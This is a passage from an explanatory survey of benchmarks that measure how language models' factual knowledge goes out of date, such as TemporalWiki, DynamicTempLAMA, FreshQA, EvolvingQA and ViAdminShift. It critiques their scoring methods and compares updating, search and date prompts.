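Each TemporalWiki test item is a subject, relation and object joined together, such as "Carlo Alighiero place of death Rome", rather than a full sentence. Jang and colleagues considered using sentence templates from an earlier test, but more than half of the facts did not fit them. The researchers attribute the high perplexities, all above 200, to the unnatural format of the items.

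The format may also distort comparisons between the two kinds of fact. In September, Initial had a lower perplexity on changed facts (365) than on unchanged ones (386), although it had not been trained on September's text. After light-tuning, its perplexity was higher on changed facts (143) than on unchanged ones (117). The original numbers must therefore partly reflect how well the model handles the strings, and not only what it knows.

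Averaging causes another problem. The published score is the mean of the perplexities of individual facts, so facts to which the model assigns very low probability dominate it. Suppose a model has a perplexity of 4 on one fact and 1,000 on another, an average of 502. If an update changes these to 40 and 500, the average improves to 270, even though the model has become much less likely to produce the first fact, the only one it had predicted well.

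Even for a single fact, lower perplexity does not guarantee a correct answer. If an update raises the probability of "Burnham" as prime minister from 0.005 to 0.05, the perplexity of that token falls from 200 to 20. But if "Starmer" still has a probability of 0.5, the model will usually name Starmer. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) describes a related weakness in averaging over tokens. It compares a string of zeros with a string that differs only in its last token, a 1, and finds that their perplexities move closer together. Scoring only the object of a fact, as *When to Review* does with TemporalWiki's facts, reduces this problem.

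After light-tuning the models, Jang and colleagues scored their answers directly, using F1 on a scale of 100. Every score was between 2.08 and 7.54, so the models recalled very few of these facts under any condition. Initial, which had not trained on any of the updates, scored about 3 on changed facts. The highest score on changed facts in any month was LoRA's 4.48 in September, compared with 3.19 for Initial. That gain is equivalent to about 23 more correct answers out of 1,776.

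The methods also rank differently by F1 than by perplexity. RecAdam had much lower perplexity than LoRA on changed facts in all four months of the main results, but LoRA had higher F1 each time. K-Adapter had the highest F1 on unchanged facts in every month, though never by much more than a tenth of a point. Full scored below Initial on both kinds of fact in all four months. It is hard to see why further training on Wikipedia would make a model worse at recalling facts from it. The learning rate or the light-tuning may have put Full at a disadvantage, in which case it is a poor standard for judging the other methods.

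Low scores make forgetting hard to measure, since a model cannot forget a fact it never knew. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2024), in *Train-Attention*, argue that existing benchmarks do not clearly show the trade-off between learning and retention. Their test uses 500 facts that the model gets wrong before the update and 500 that it gets right. Accuracy therefore starts at 0% on the facts to learn and 100% on the facts to retain, so any change is easy to interpret. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) applies a similar idea to Wikipedia snapshots from November 2025 to February 2026. It grades the answers models generate, but it has only 50 validation questions of each kind, so one answer changes the score by two percentage points.

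The original test facts are also now too old to test whether recent models learn new knowledge. *When to Review* used them in 2026 on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a model with about three billion weights and a knowledge cutoff later than 2021. Both Changed and Unchanged facts were old knowledge for this model, so the test could measure only retention. Ordinary continual pretraining nearly tripled perplexity on both. These perplexities are not comparable with GPT-2's because the two models divide text into tokens differently.

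### Which conclusions hold

The best-supported result is that training on a month's edited text makes the model assign a higher probability to that month's changed facts. This was true of all five Diffset conditions in all four months, with and without light-tuning. It doesn't show that the models learned the facts, since they still answered nearly all of the questions incorrectly.

There is also good evidence that ordinary updates damage older knowledge and that the damage tends to accumulate. Freezing the original weights, as K-Adapter does, reduces the damage. K-Adapter had also done well on Jang and colleagues' earlier benchmark, where its reported ratio of forgetting to learning was 0.33, compared with 1.08 for ordinary continual pretraining.

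The results do not support a general ranking of the methods. Mix-review, which replays old text, was the worst method in the earlier benchmark but had the best average in TemporalWiki's final month. The two benchmarks used different models, scoring and sources of old text, so it is unclear which difference made replay look better. Training on Diffsets takes less computing time than training on full snapshots, but whether it gives better results depends on the measure and the month.

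These results all come from one model with 774 million weights and four months of updates. Later work has used larger models and more text. *TiC-LM* (2025) includes an expanded version of TemporalWiki's test, and *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) covers models with up to 7–8 billion weights.

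## Testing a model for drift without updating it

An evaluation-only benchmark measures drift by comparing an unmodified model's answers with the facts of successive periods. Margatina and colleagues describe work on adapting models as parallel to theirs. In their view, the major difference between TemporalWiki and their benchmark, DynamicTempLAMA, is that TemporalWiki also supplies training text.

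| | Adaptation benchmark, such as TemporalWiki | Evaluation-only benchmark, such as DynamicTempLAMA |
|---|---|---|
| What it supplies | Training text for each month, with matching test facts | Test facts for each quarter and code for making more, but no training text |
| What varies | The updating method and the number of updates | The date of the facts and the choice of model |
| What stays fixed | The starting model and the training text | The weights of each model |
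| Who can run it | Anyone with the model's weights and the hardware to train it | Anyone who can run the model and read its token probabilities |

### From TempLAMA to DynamicTempLAMA

DynamicTempLAMA is a revision of TempLAMA, a set of fill-in-the-blank questions that Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*. From the November 2020 Wikidata snapshot, they selected 482,000 facts that had a start or end date after 2010 and whose subject and object both had Wikipedia pages. They chose nine relations in which the object often changes, such as sports team, employer and head of government, and wrote a sentence template for each. Using the 1,000 most frequent subjects per relation, they produced 50,310 questions, each tied to one year between 2010 and 2020. For example, the answer to "Cristiano Ronaldo plays for ___" is Real Madrid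 for 2012 and Juventus for 2019.

TempLAMA therefore sorts facts by valid time, the dates on which they were true, whereas TemporalWiki sorts them by when an editor recorded them. TempLAMA puts a late entry about an old event under the right year if the editor gave its dates. When a start date was missing, Dhingra and colleagues assumed that the fact had been true since the beginning of the period they covered, which must sometimes be wrong.

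They built the set to test a training method that puts the year in front of each piece of text, as in "year: 2014". They trained versions of T5 on news from 2010 to 2018 and scored them by F1, out of 100. The model trained without years scored 28.1 on questions about 2010–18 and 19.8 on questions about 2019–20, while the model trained with years scored 29.6 and 22.2. The gain on the later questions came only from facts that had not changed, since no model predicted any of the changes after its training period.

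TempLAMA has a weakness as a test of knowledge about time, because the correct answer to 70.69% of its questions is the subject's most frequent one, according to *Towards Benchmarking and Improving the Temporal Reasoning Capability of Large Language Models* (2023). A model that always named the club where a player stayed longest would do well without taking the year into account. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) still uses the set to study how four models with seven to eight billion weights process the year in a question.

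Margatina and colleagues changed TempLAMA and how it was used. They released code that builds new test sets for any period, by month, quarter or year, and extended the scoring to masked models such as RoBERTa, which fill in blanks. They did no finetuning and used the set to track how models perform over time rather than to find the best way of adapting them.

Dhingra and colleagues finetuned their models on a small part of TempLAMA to teach them the answer format. For one version of T5, this raised F1 on the 2010–18 questions from 5.4 to 17.8, even though the test shared no subjects with the finetuning examples, so much of the original failure was probably due to format. Margatina and colleagues do not finetune, because they consider training a model while evaluating it impractical and think it may introduce its own biases. Without finetuning, a wrong answer may only mean that the model could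 not handle the sentence, so they treat their scores as a lower bound on what a model knows.

DynamicTempLAMA adds seven relations, including citizenship and profession, to the original nine, but the new ones make up only about 3% of the examples. Sports teams account for 31% and positions held for 22%. The templates give more natural sentences than TemporalWiki's strings of subject, relation and object, though some are still clumsy, such as "Yulia Putintseva is Kazakhstan citizen".

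The published set covers January 2019 to June 2022, divided into quarters. Within each quarter, Margatina and colleagues label every fact by comparing it with the quarter before:

- **Unchanged** facts have the same answer as before. They measure how well a model preserves knowledge.
- **Updated** facts have a different answer.
- **New** facts were not there before.
- **Deleted** facts have disappeared. Margatina and colleagues find the results on these hard to interpret, because it is unclear why a fact has disappeared from Wikidata.

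For Ronaldo's team, the accepted answer is Juventus in the second quarter of 2021, Juventus or Manchester United in the third, and Manchester United in the fourth. The example sentences contain no date, so a fixed model receives the same input each time and gives the same answer. If that answer is "Juventus", it is marked right in the second and third quarters and wrong in the fourth, which is how the test shows drift.

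The benchmark is also quick to extend. In the project's repository, *Dynamic Evaluation of Language Model Robustness on Temporal Concept Drift*, Margatina and colleagues estimate that extracting the facts from a copy of Wikidata takes about 20 minutes and building the test sets takes five.

### Three ways to score an answer

**Single-token probing** replaces the answer with one blank and checks whether the correct answer is among the tokens the model considers most probable. This works only for single-token answers, and few answers are that short. "Mario Draghi" is three tokens in RoBERTa's vocabulary and "Juventus F.C." is five. Restricting the test to single-token answers cuts it from about 8,700 examples per quarter to about 470.

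**Multi-token generation** has the model generate an answer of each length from one to five tokens. For a three-token answer, Margatina and colleagues insert three blanks and run the model three times. It fills one blank per run, from left to right, with its earlier choices in place. They compare the generated text with the accepted answers using F1 and other measures of overlap. This test also excludes answers of more than five tokens, such as "United States women's national soccer team", which has seven.

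The third method, **pseudo-log-likelihood**, measures how probable the correct answer is instead of generating one. Ordinary perplexity isn't available for RoBERTa, because the model predicts a hidden token from the words on both sides of it, not only from the earlier ones. In *Masked Language Model Scoring*, Salazar, Liang and colleagues (2019) hide each token of a sentence in turn and add up the log-probabilities:

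PLL(W) = Σ ln p(tokenₜ | all other tokens in W)

W is the sentence, and the sum runs over its tokens. A sentence of ten tokens needs ten copies, each with a different token hidden. The corresponding *pseudo-perplexity* over a set of sentences with N tokens in total is

PPPL = exp( −(1/N) × Σ PLL(W) )

As with ordinary perplexity, lower is better. Margatina and colleagues call their scores pseudo-log-likelihoods, but they are probably pseudo-perplexities, because they are positive and lower values are better, whereas log-likelihoods would be negative and higher values would be better. One two-token answer also has a score of 307.3, which as a log-likelihood with its sign reversed would mean an implausibly small probability of about e⁻³⁰⁷.

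### What eleven quarterly models showed

Loureiro, Barbieri and colleagues (2022) built the models in *TimeLMs*. They trained RoBERTa on 90 million tweets from before 2020, then updated it every three months with another 4.2 million. Margatina and colleagues tested the eleven models from the fourth quarter of 2019 to the second quarter of 2022, treating each as fixed. The models share one vocabulary, so they all split a given answer into the same tokens.

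All eleven models scored about the same with single-token probing, but later models did gradually better with multi-token generation. Margatina and colleagues say the single-token scores are flat because the test consists almost entirely of unchanged facts. Earlier in the paper, however, they report that about 96% of the single-token examples are updated facts and only 0.3% are unchanged.

The counts in the paper's appendix resolve the contradiction. Averaged over the thirteen quarters, about 96% of the single-token examples are unchanged and 0.3% are updated, so the earlier passage swaps the two labels. The single-token test contains only 18 updated facts over all thirteen quarters, with none in three of them, so it could hardly have detected drift in any model.

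The multi-token set is better, with 56 to 296 updated facts per quarter, but these still make up only 1.8% of the total. The number is usually highest in the first and third quarters, probably in part because many footballers change clubs in January and in the summer.

This imbalance also affects the pseudo-log-likelihood results, which pool all kinds of facts. The table gives the scores of five of the models on facts from four quarters, with lower scores being better.

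| Model trained on tweets up to | Facts of late 2019 | Facts of late 2020 | Facts of late 2021 | Facts of spring 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, fourth quarter | 34.44 | 34.02 | 34.92 | 35.31 |
| 2020, first quarter | 24.45 | 23.98 | 24.20 | 24.42 |
| 2020, fourth quarter | 25.68 | 25.51 | 25.69 | 25.72 |
| 2021, fourth quarter | 23.41 | 23.37 | 23.58 | 23.61 |
| 2022, second quarter | 21.42 | 21.25 | 21.31 | 21.39 |

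Each model's scores vary little across the thirteen quarters, with the worst no more than 4.5% above the best. The model from early 2020 did as well on the facts of spring 2022 as on those of late 2019, so by this score alone, it had not gone out of date.

The scores stay flat largely because of how the test is designed. A fixed model gives an unchanged fact the same score in every quarter, because the sentence and the answer are the same. Changes do accumulate, so by mid-2022 a model from the end of 2019 is tested on more altered answers than a single quarter's 1.8%. But the ten quarters between contain only 1,509 updates, which is 18% of one quarter's test even if no fact changed twice. Margatina and colleagues report median scores, and a minority of that size has little effect on a median.

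The columns vary much more than the rows, but this doesn't show that newer models know newer facts. Margatina and colleagues take the last model's having the best score in every quarter as evidence that training on recent text is effective, but its lead is about the same on old and recent facts. Compared with the model from early 2020, its score (lower is better) was 12.4% lower on the facts of spring 2022 and 12.2% lower on those of spring 2019, which both models' training text covered. The second model in the table was trained on only about 5% more tweets than the first, yet its score was roughly 30% lower on old and recent facts alike. Most of that improvement must come from something other than learning new facts, perhaps from handling the template sentences better.

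The scores also got worse between the third and fourth quarters of 2020, from about 22 to about 26. Margatina and colleagues suggest that either the data shifted unusually strongly or the training was less successful that quarter. The second explanation does not fit what Loureiro and colleagues found on ordinary tweets, where the fourth-quarter model did slightly better than the third-quarter model in all eight test periods.

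Those tweets also show that this series of models goes out of date. Loureiro and colleagues set aside 300,000 tweets from each quarter and found that a model's pseudo-perplexity rose by almost 10% after a year. For the early 2020 model, it was 13.68% higher on tweets from late 2021 than on tweets from its own quarter. Comparing two models on the same text is safer, because some periods may be harder to predict than others. The next table shows how far the early 2020 model's score was above the late 2021 model's on both kinds of test.

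| Test material | From early 2020 | From late 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 1.2% | 15.2% |
| DynamicTempLAMA facts, pooled | 4.6% | 2.6% |

As the material gets newer, the older model falls far behind on tweets but catches up slightly on the pooled facts. The tests measure different kinds of drift, since tweets also contain new words and topics. Still, the pooled score is a poor warning signal because it moves in the wrong direction for a model nearly two years out of date.

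Margatina and colleagues propose a more suitable measure of temporal robustness, which is to test a model only on updated and new facts from after its own date. Their overall results don't use this measure, but a separate analysis comes closer. For each model, they used multi-token generation to test updated facts from the quarter before its date, its own quarter and the quarter after. Results varied between models, but scores most often peaked in the model's own quarter. The model had learned that quarter's changes and did worse on the next quarter's, which came after its date.

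The three quarters contain different facts, so any one peak could reflect an easier test. Differences in difficulty would not easily explain peaks in many models, because each model's middle quarter is the previous model's last quarter. The pattern is therefore modest but real evidence of drift in facts, and it comes from less than 2% of the benchmark's examples.

### Why the old prime minister kept the better score

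In the first quarter of 2021, Mario Draghi replaced Giuseppe Conte as prime minister of Italy. Margatina and colleagues used the sentence "___ is the head of the government of Italy" to compare how four of the models scored the two names. A lower score again means a more probable answer.

| Model trained on tweets up to | Giuseppe Conte | Mario Draghi | Accepted answer in that quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
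| 2020, fourth quarter | 3.8 | 33.3 | Conte |
| 2021, first quarter | 3.5 | 22.7 | Conte or Draghi |
| 2021, second quarter | 3.5 | 25.7 | Draghi |
| 2021, third quarter | 3.8 | 23.8 | Draghi |

Draghi's score improved in the quarter he took office, falling by about a third, and it stayed well below its old level. This suggests that the model learned something about him from the tweets of early 2021. But Conte's score hardly moved, and all four models assigned his name a far higher probability than Draghi's. If the name with the better score were taken as the model's answer, the answer would still be Conte for every model, including the two trained on tweets from after he had left office.

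Margatina and colleagues warn that comparing the scores of different answers is not always helpful, because how common a word is can hide what a model knows. The number of tokens, five in Conte's name and three in Draghi's, may matter as well. Kauf and Ivanova (2023) show in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring* that the original method inflates the scores of words split into several tokens. If "Giuseppe" were split into "Gi", "use" and "ppe", a model predicting the hidden "use" would still see "Gi" and "ppe", and could complete the spelling without knowing anything about Italian politics. Kauf and Ivanova's correction also hides the later pieces of the same word, so the model has to predict "Gi" without seeing "use" or "ppe".

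The same bias may explain a more extreme case. In late 2021, the footballer Alex Morgan played for both the United States women's national team and a club, Orlando Pride, so both answers count as correct. One model gave the national team, a seven-token answer, a score of 1.6 and the club, a two-token answer, 307.3. In such cases, it is safer to compare one answer's scores across models, as with Draghi's improvement from 33.3 to 22.7, than to compare two answers within one model.

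### Question sets that people keep current

DynamicTempLAMA covers only facts that Wikidata stores with dates, and scoring a model on it requires the model's token probabilities. Other evaluation-only benchmarks use ordinary questions and grade the text of the model's responses, so researchers can also test models whose weights are private. The reference answers must be revised regularly, or the benchmark itself goes out of date and can mark correct responses wrong. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem.

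One solution is to keep asking new questions. *RealTime QA* (Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues, 2022) describes a platform that took about 30 multiple-choice questions a week from the news quizzes of CNN, USA Today and The Week. The platform posted each set on Saturday, and research teams could submit answers until the next set appeared. The systems could search for information, so the benchmark measures whether a whole system is up to date, not only its model's weights.

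Kasai and colleagues also ran GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model, with and without retrieved documents. The table shows its results on 1,470 questions from June 2022 to June 2023. For the results in the last column, GPT-3 had to write the answer itself, and only an exact match counted as correct.

| Documents given to GPT-3 | Multiple choice, % correct | Written answers, % exact match |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.9 | 15.3 |
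| Wikipedia articles from December 2018 | 43.9 | 13.3 |
| Results of a news search | 66.5 | 34.6 |

Current documents more than doubled the share of exact matches, but old ones did not help. About a tenth of the questions, such as one about the year Internet Explorer first appeared, don't need recent information, and these may account for much of the 15.3%. Kasai and colleagues scored 96.7% when they used Google to answer a sample of 300 questions themselves.

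When the search returned nothing useful, GPT-3 tended to give an outdated answer. For example, one question in July 2022 was about which head of state had announced his resignation that week. The expected answer was Boris Johnson, but the retrieved articles were mostly about resignations in 2021, and GPT-3 answered Andrew Cuomo, who had resigned as governor of New York that year.

Each set of questions was open for only a week, so a falling score could mean either that the quizzes were getting harder or that the model was going out of date. The archive is more useful for measuring drift, because researchers can test one model on questions from many dates. Stanford AIMS's *RealTime QA* page lists 7,877 items and results for 94 systems, and marks the benchmark as saturated, meaning that scores are too close to the maximum to separate the best systems. Newer sets cover more recent dates. PELCRA's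 *LLMLagBench* uses more than 1,700 questions about news events between January 2021 and October 2025 to estimate when a model's training text ends. Daily Oracle adds forecasting questions from each day's news.

The opposite solution is to keep the questions and revise the answers. Vu, Iyyer and colleagues (2023) did this in *FreshLLMs* with FreshQA, a set of 600 questions divided equally into four types:

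- **Never-changing**, such as which breed of dog Elizabeth II was famous for keeping.
- **Slow-changing**, where the answer typically changes over several years, such as how many vehicle models Tesla offers.
- **Fast-changing**, where it typically changes within a year, such as which game most recently won the Spiel des Jahres, a German board game award.
- **False-premise**, such as in which round Novak Djokovic lost at the 2022 Australian Open. He was not allowed to play.

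Vu and colleagues left out questions whose answers were likely to change more than once a week, and set a date for the next review of each remaining question. They used a relaxed score, which requires only that the main answer is correct, and a strict score, which requires every statement in the response to be true and current.

The models tested on 26 April 2023 had between 770 million and 540 billion weights, and none could search the web. Overall accuracy ranged from 0.8% to 46.4% on the relaxed score and from 0.8% to 32.0% on the strict one. GPT-4 was generally the best model on questions about fast-changing or recent facts, but it never exceeded 15% on either score. Larger models were not reliably better at fast-changing questions, which is consistent with the answers being missing from the training text. Adding search results to GPT-4's input raised its overall strict accuracy by 49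 percentage points.

A correct answer to a fast-changing question doesn't prove that a model is current. *Succession* won the Emmy for best drama series in 2020 and was again the most recent winner when Vu and colleagues wrote their paper. A model from 2021 could therefore have given the right answer from old knowledge.

These results all come from one day, so they compare types of question but do not show how any model's accuracy changes over time. Researchers could measure that change with the FreshLLMs repository, which keeps older versions of the answers. It listed almost weekly versions from February to October 2024, and a copy held by Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, includes one from 6 May 2025. Researchers could run a model once on the 600 questions and mark the same responses against each version. Any change in the score would then come from the revised answers, and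 the never-changing questions would serve as a control. Vu and colleagues instead encourage researchers to use the latest version, which is the right choice for finding out how current a model is today but measures its accuracy at only one date.

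## Telling outdated answers from missing ones

An accuracy score counts all wrong answers alike. When facts change and developers update a model, its errors can be of three kinds:

- **Outdated:** the model gives an answer that used to be correct.
- **Missing:** the model never learned a new fact, so it declines to answer or makes something up.
- **Lost:** the model gets a fact wrong that it used to know and that has not changed.

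The invented answers below show how two models can score the same and have different problems.

| Question | Correct answer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the British prime minister? | Andy Burnham | Keir Starmer (outdated) | Andy Burnham |
| In which month did Burnham take office? | July 2026 | "I don't know" (missing) | July 2026 |
| What is the capital of Peru? | Lima | Lima | Cusco (lost) |
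| Which company made the iPod Touch? | Apple | Apple | Sony (lost) |

Both models score 50%. Model A could be a model that was never updated, and it needs newer text in its weights or its input. Model B could be the same model after a damaging update. More training on recent text would probably make it worse, but replay might help.

DynamicTempLAMA sorts its questions by whether the fact is unchanged, updated or new. To tell whether a wrong answer is outdated, a benchmark has to store the old answer as well as sort the questions.

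### Do updated models keep the old answer?

*Carpe Diem* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2023) introduced EvolvingQA, an adaptation benchmark that does this. It uses monthly Wikipedia snapshots from February to August 2023. As in TemporalWiki, the training text consists of the differences between snapshots, but only from articles with more than 500 characters of changed text. The tests are ordinary questions that GPT-3.5 wrote from the same snapshots. There are 49,504 questions on passages that stayed the same throughout, roughly 30,000 to 39,000 a month on new text, and 1,672 to 8,462 a month on edited facts.

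For the edited facts, GPT-3.5 compared the old and new versions of a passage to check whether any fact had changed. If so, it wrote a question with an outdated answer and an updated one. The prompt's example was Alaska's rank by size if it were an independent country, which was 16th in the February text and 17th in the March text. The rank presumably changed because the text was corrected, so an "outdated" answer here can also be an error that was later fixed. Further prompts removed pairs of answers that meant the same, such as "28" and "Twenty-Eight", and answers that the passage did not support.

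Kim and colleagues trained T5 on the February snapshot and then updated it six times. Before each test, they finetuned it on 80,000 other questions about unchanged facts to teach it the format. The table shows the percentage of exact matches on the August tests.

| Condition | Unchanged facts | New facts | Edited facts, updated answer | Edited facts, outdated answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never updated | 5.17 | 4.03 | 2.33 | 2.65 |
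| Ordinary continual pretraining | 3.11 | 3.43 | 2.05 | 2.10 |
| K-Adapter | 4.45 | 4.25 | 2.70 | 2.58 |
| LoRA | 4.37 | 4.13 | 2.54 | 2.55 |
| Search instead of updating | 40.00 | 23.33 | 21.33 | 4.28 |

After six updates, the models gave the outdated answer about as often as the updated one. Kim and colleagues conclude that continual pretraining fails to remove outdated knowledge. But the model that was never updated, which had read only the old version, gave the outdated answer just 2.65% of the time. About 95% of its answers to these questions matched neither version, so there was very little old knowledge to remove. The loss of unchanged facts is clearer. The model lost 40% of its correct answers about them with ordinary continual pretraining, compared with 14% with K-Adapter.

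Kim and colleagues also ran a forced-choice test, in which the model chose whichever of the two stored answers it assigned the higher probability. It chose the outdated answer more than half the time in 23 of the 24 combinations of method and month, but never more than 54.5% of the time. Updating the model reduced that share by less than three percentage points. The results are close to chance even for the model that was never updated, which again suggests that it had learned little about either answer.

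Edits are hard to learn, possibly because they give a weak training signal. A gradient specifies how each weight should change to make a piece of text more probable, and Kim and colleagues found much smaller gradients for edited passages than for new ones. They suggest that an edited passage looks so much like the old one that the model already predicts most of it. If so, updates might work better if training counted the altered words more heavily, although they did not test this.

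Search was far more effective, giving the updated answer five times as often as the outdated one. But the test was easy for search because many questions repeat the wording of the passage that answers them.

### Search finds old answers as well as new ones

Tang, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *EvoWiki*, compared search with further training on two larger models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. They used Wikidata and Wikipedia snapshots from September 2021, January 2024 and May 2024 to sort facts about people into three groups:

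- **Stable** facts are the same in all three snapshots (3,819 questions).
- **Evolved** facts were already there in 2021 but have changed since (3,491 questions).
- **Uncharted** facts first appeared after January 2024 (2,954 questions).

For evolved facts, Tang and colleagues reported accuracy twice, once counting only the latest answer as correct and once also accepting outdated ones. The difference is the share of outdated answers. The table shows Llama's results on single-fact questions, as percentages.

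| Condition | Stable, correct | Uncharted, correct | Evolved, latest answer | Evolved, outdated answer | Evolved, neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 32 | 11 | 7 | 18 | 75 |
| Further training | 39 | 17 | 10 | 21 | 69 |
| Search | 78 | 73 | 49 | 24 | 27 |
| Question training and search | 83 | 79 | 57 | 22 | 21 |
| Given the sentence with the answer | 87 | 84 | 75 | 8 | 17 |

"Further training" combines continual pretraining on the Wikipedia articles with finetuning on questions that Llama wrote about them. "Question training" is the finetuning alone, which worked best with search.

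Search greatly reduced missing answers but raised the share of outdated answers from 18% to 24%, probably because a current article about a footballer or politician also names former clubs or posts. When Llama received only the sentence that states the current fact, outdated answers fell to 8%. A search system therefore needs to find both the right article and the passage in it that is still true.

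Tang and colleagues describe combining search with training as synergistic, but for Llama this depends on the kind of training. Finetuning on questions raised accuracy with search on evolved facts from 49% to 57%, while continual pretraining alone lowered it to 44%. Some of the gain from finetuning may come from better reading or shorter answers, since finetuning raised accuracy by about five points even when the prompt contained the sentence with the answer.

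Questions that chain two or three facts were much harder. When the facts were stable, search lowered Llama's accuracy on these questions from 22% to 19%, because it often returned irrelevant passages. Adding question training raised accuracy to 24%, but the best result without search was 29%. Search therefore works well for supplying a single missing fact but poorly for questions that need several.

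The division into three groups is imprecise. Llama answered 11% of uncharted questions correctly without help, more than the 7% for evolved facts, although most uncharted facts should have been absent from its training text. This may be because of lucky guesses and older facts that were added to Wikidata late. Some evolved facts changed between September 2021 and Llama's cutoff in December 2023, so its training text may have contained both the old and new answers.

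### Choosing the new answer but writing the old one

*When Facts Change* (Nakshatri, Roy and colleagues, 2025) looks only at changes that happened before a model's cutoff. Its evaluation-only benchmark, evolveQA, has up to 922 questions drawn from dated announcements about Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services and from World Health Organization reports on disease outbreaks. One question is about the maximum storage capacity that a data-transfer device supports. For each model, the correct answer is the latest one published before its cutoff.

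Twelve models answered each question in an open form and as multiple choice. Where possible, the wrong options included answers that used to be correct. The models got 12–51% right in the open form and 53–76% in multiple choice. On the Amazon questions, GPT-5-mini scored 30% in the open form and 60% in multiple choice. Between 23% and 54% of the open answers were outdated.

Nakshatri and colleagues then checked the multiple-choice responses to questions for which a model had written an outdated answer. On average, the models chose the current answer in 32% of these cases for the health reports, 41% for Microsoft and 45% for Amazon. Nakshatri and colleagues conclude that the models have the newer knowledge but fail to recall it. This is plausible, but guessing makes the effect look larger than it is. A model choosing at random among four options would be right 25% of the time, not far below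 the 32% for the health reports.

Multiple choice also helps with facts that never changed. On a control set of such facts from the Amazon announcements, GPT-5-mini scored 55% in the open form and 82% in multiple choice. This 27-point gap is close to the 30-point gap for changed facts. The model's much lower scores on changed facts in both formats are stronger evidence that change causes errors.

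If a model already holds the new answer, a better prompt may be enough to get it, without retraining on the same facts. Nakshatri and colleagues found that adding the current date to the prompt generally did not help. Adding the exact topic of the question raised accuracy by up to 11%, but users can't be expected to supply that when they ask an ordinary question.

### One reform with built-in controls

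A date can be very effective in other conditions. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) tested models on a single event that changed thousands of facts. On 1 July 2025, Vietnam reduced its 63 provinces to 34, abolished its 696 districts and replaced 10,035 local units, which the paper calls wards, with 3,321. An official conversion table supplies the old and new answers. The reform left 11 provinces and a small number of wards unchanged, and questions about these serve as controls.

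Seven small models with no information about the reform performed as expected. When neither the ward nor its province had changed, they answered 73–91% of questions correctly. When both had changed, they answered at most 1% correctly and gave the old answer 88–95% of the time. The control questions, where neither unit had changed, contain the name of the unit they ask about, so a high score on them shows that a model keeps an unchanged name, not that it has learned Vietnamese geography.

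Phan and Nguyen also asked 67 models which province certain old wards now belong to. They counted a model as knowing about the reform if it gave the new province for at least half of the wards when the question mentioned the reform. Twenty models met this threshold, but when the question didn't mention the reform, 14 of them gave only the new province in at most 11% of their answers. A typical outdated answer would place Hòa Hiệp commune in Bà Rịa–Vũng Tàu, a province that is now part of Ho Chi Minh City.

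Six models answered every question correctly when "as of" and a recent month were added to it, without any mention of a reform. This is strong evidence that these models had learned the current answers but defaulted to outdated ones when the question had no date. Some other models improved less, such as Claude Haiku 5.5, which rose to only 20%.

Some of the errors would mislead a user more than others. Claude Fable 5.1 gave only the new province in 2% of cases, but in 70% it named the old province and then explained the change. A strict score counts answers that explain the change this way as failures, and so would a program that reads only the first province named.

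The position of the date also mattered. Developers often put today's date in the *system prompt*, the instructions a model receives before the user's message. With the date there and reasoning (working through intermediate steps before answering) switched off, 10 of 12 models still named only the old province in 68–100% of their answers. With reasoning on and "as of" in the question itself, seven of eight models never named only the old province. Each figure comes from one run on 80 wards, so small differences between models mean little.

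A model could read a question that names an abolished district as a question about the old map. To test this, Phan and Nguyen named current wards instead. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash still gave the old province for 82% of names that had also existed before the reform, but Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 put the new province first in 85–93% of their answers. So the wording of the original question explains much of the problem for these two Claude models, but not for DeepSeek.

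Hints about change can also cause wrong answers about things that haven't changed. On questions about wards and provinces that had not changed, mentioning the reform reduced Claude Haiku 5.5's accuracy from 99% to 33%. Even a plain date led Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3 to place some unchanged wards in a neighbouring province. The same models answer correctly without the hint, so these errors don't show that the facts are missing. Anyone who adds dates to questions should therefore also test the effect on unchanged facts.

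Four models, including Haiku, gave the correct new province for 68–84% of wards but the correct new name for at most 4% of renamed wards. They had learned the outline of the reform but not details like these names. No hint would be enough to fix this, because the models could get the missing details only from search or further training.

When the prompt included both an old and a new passage, the seven small models gave outdated answers 14–30% of the time, compared with 0–5% for five models that had learned about the reform in training. This fits the argument in TemporalWiki that search works better when the weights are also up to date, but doesn't prove it, because the five models also differed from the others in size or developer.

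### Detecting a changed fact from inside the model

If a fact changed after a model's cutoff, the system has to look up the new answer, but searching for every question adds cost and delay. In *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which questions need a search. They wrote 3,511 questions about 1,342 facts whose histories Wikidata records with dates, covering heads of government, head coaches, chairs of organisations and company owners. They tested six models with two to nine billion parameters and cutoffs from September 2022 to June 2024.

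The histories of who held each post make it possible to separate outdated answers from invented ones. Across the six models, 52–86% of wrong answers about facts that had changed after the cutoff named someone who had never held the post. Some of these people may be real holders missing from Wikidata, but a test that checks only for former holders would still miss most of the errors.

To find the changed facts, Elbadry and colleagues used a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally while producing an answer:

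p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of hidden-state numbers, w contains one weight for each of them, b is a constant, and σ turns the total into a probability that the fact has changed since the cutoff. Training adjusts w and b using facts whose history is known, and leaves the language model unchanged.

They tested the probe on facts it had not seen, and used only questions about years after the cutoff so that it could not rely on the year in the question. They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen changed fact receives a higher score than a randomly chosen unchanged one, which is 0.5 by chance. The probe scored between 0.80 and 0.93, while methods that look for uncertainty, inconsistency or incorrect answers averaged between 0.49 and 0.56. Low confidence is a poor sign that an answer is outdated, because models often give outdated answers with confidence.

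The probe can't be reading about a change that happened after the training text ended. It must be picking up something that makes a change likely, such as how often the post changes hands. Elbadry and colleagues therefore compared it with a formula that uses only the fact's history:

s = 1 − exp(−ρ × (years since the cutoff))

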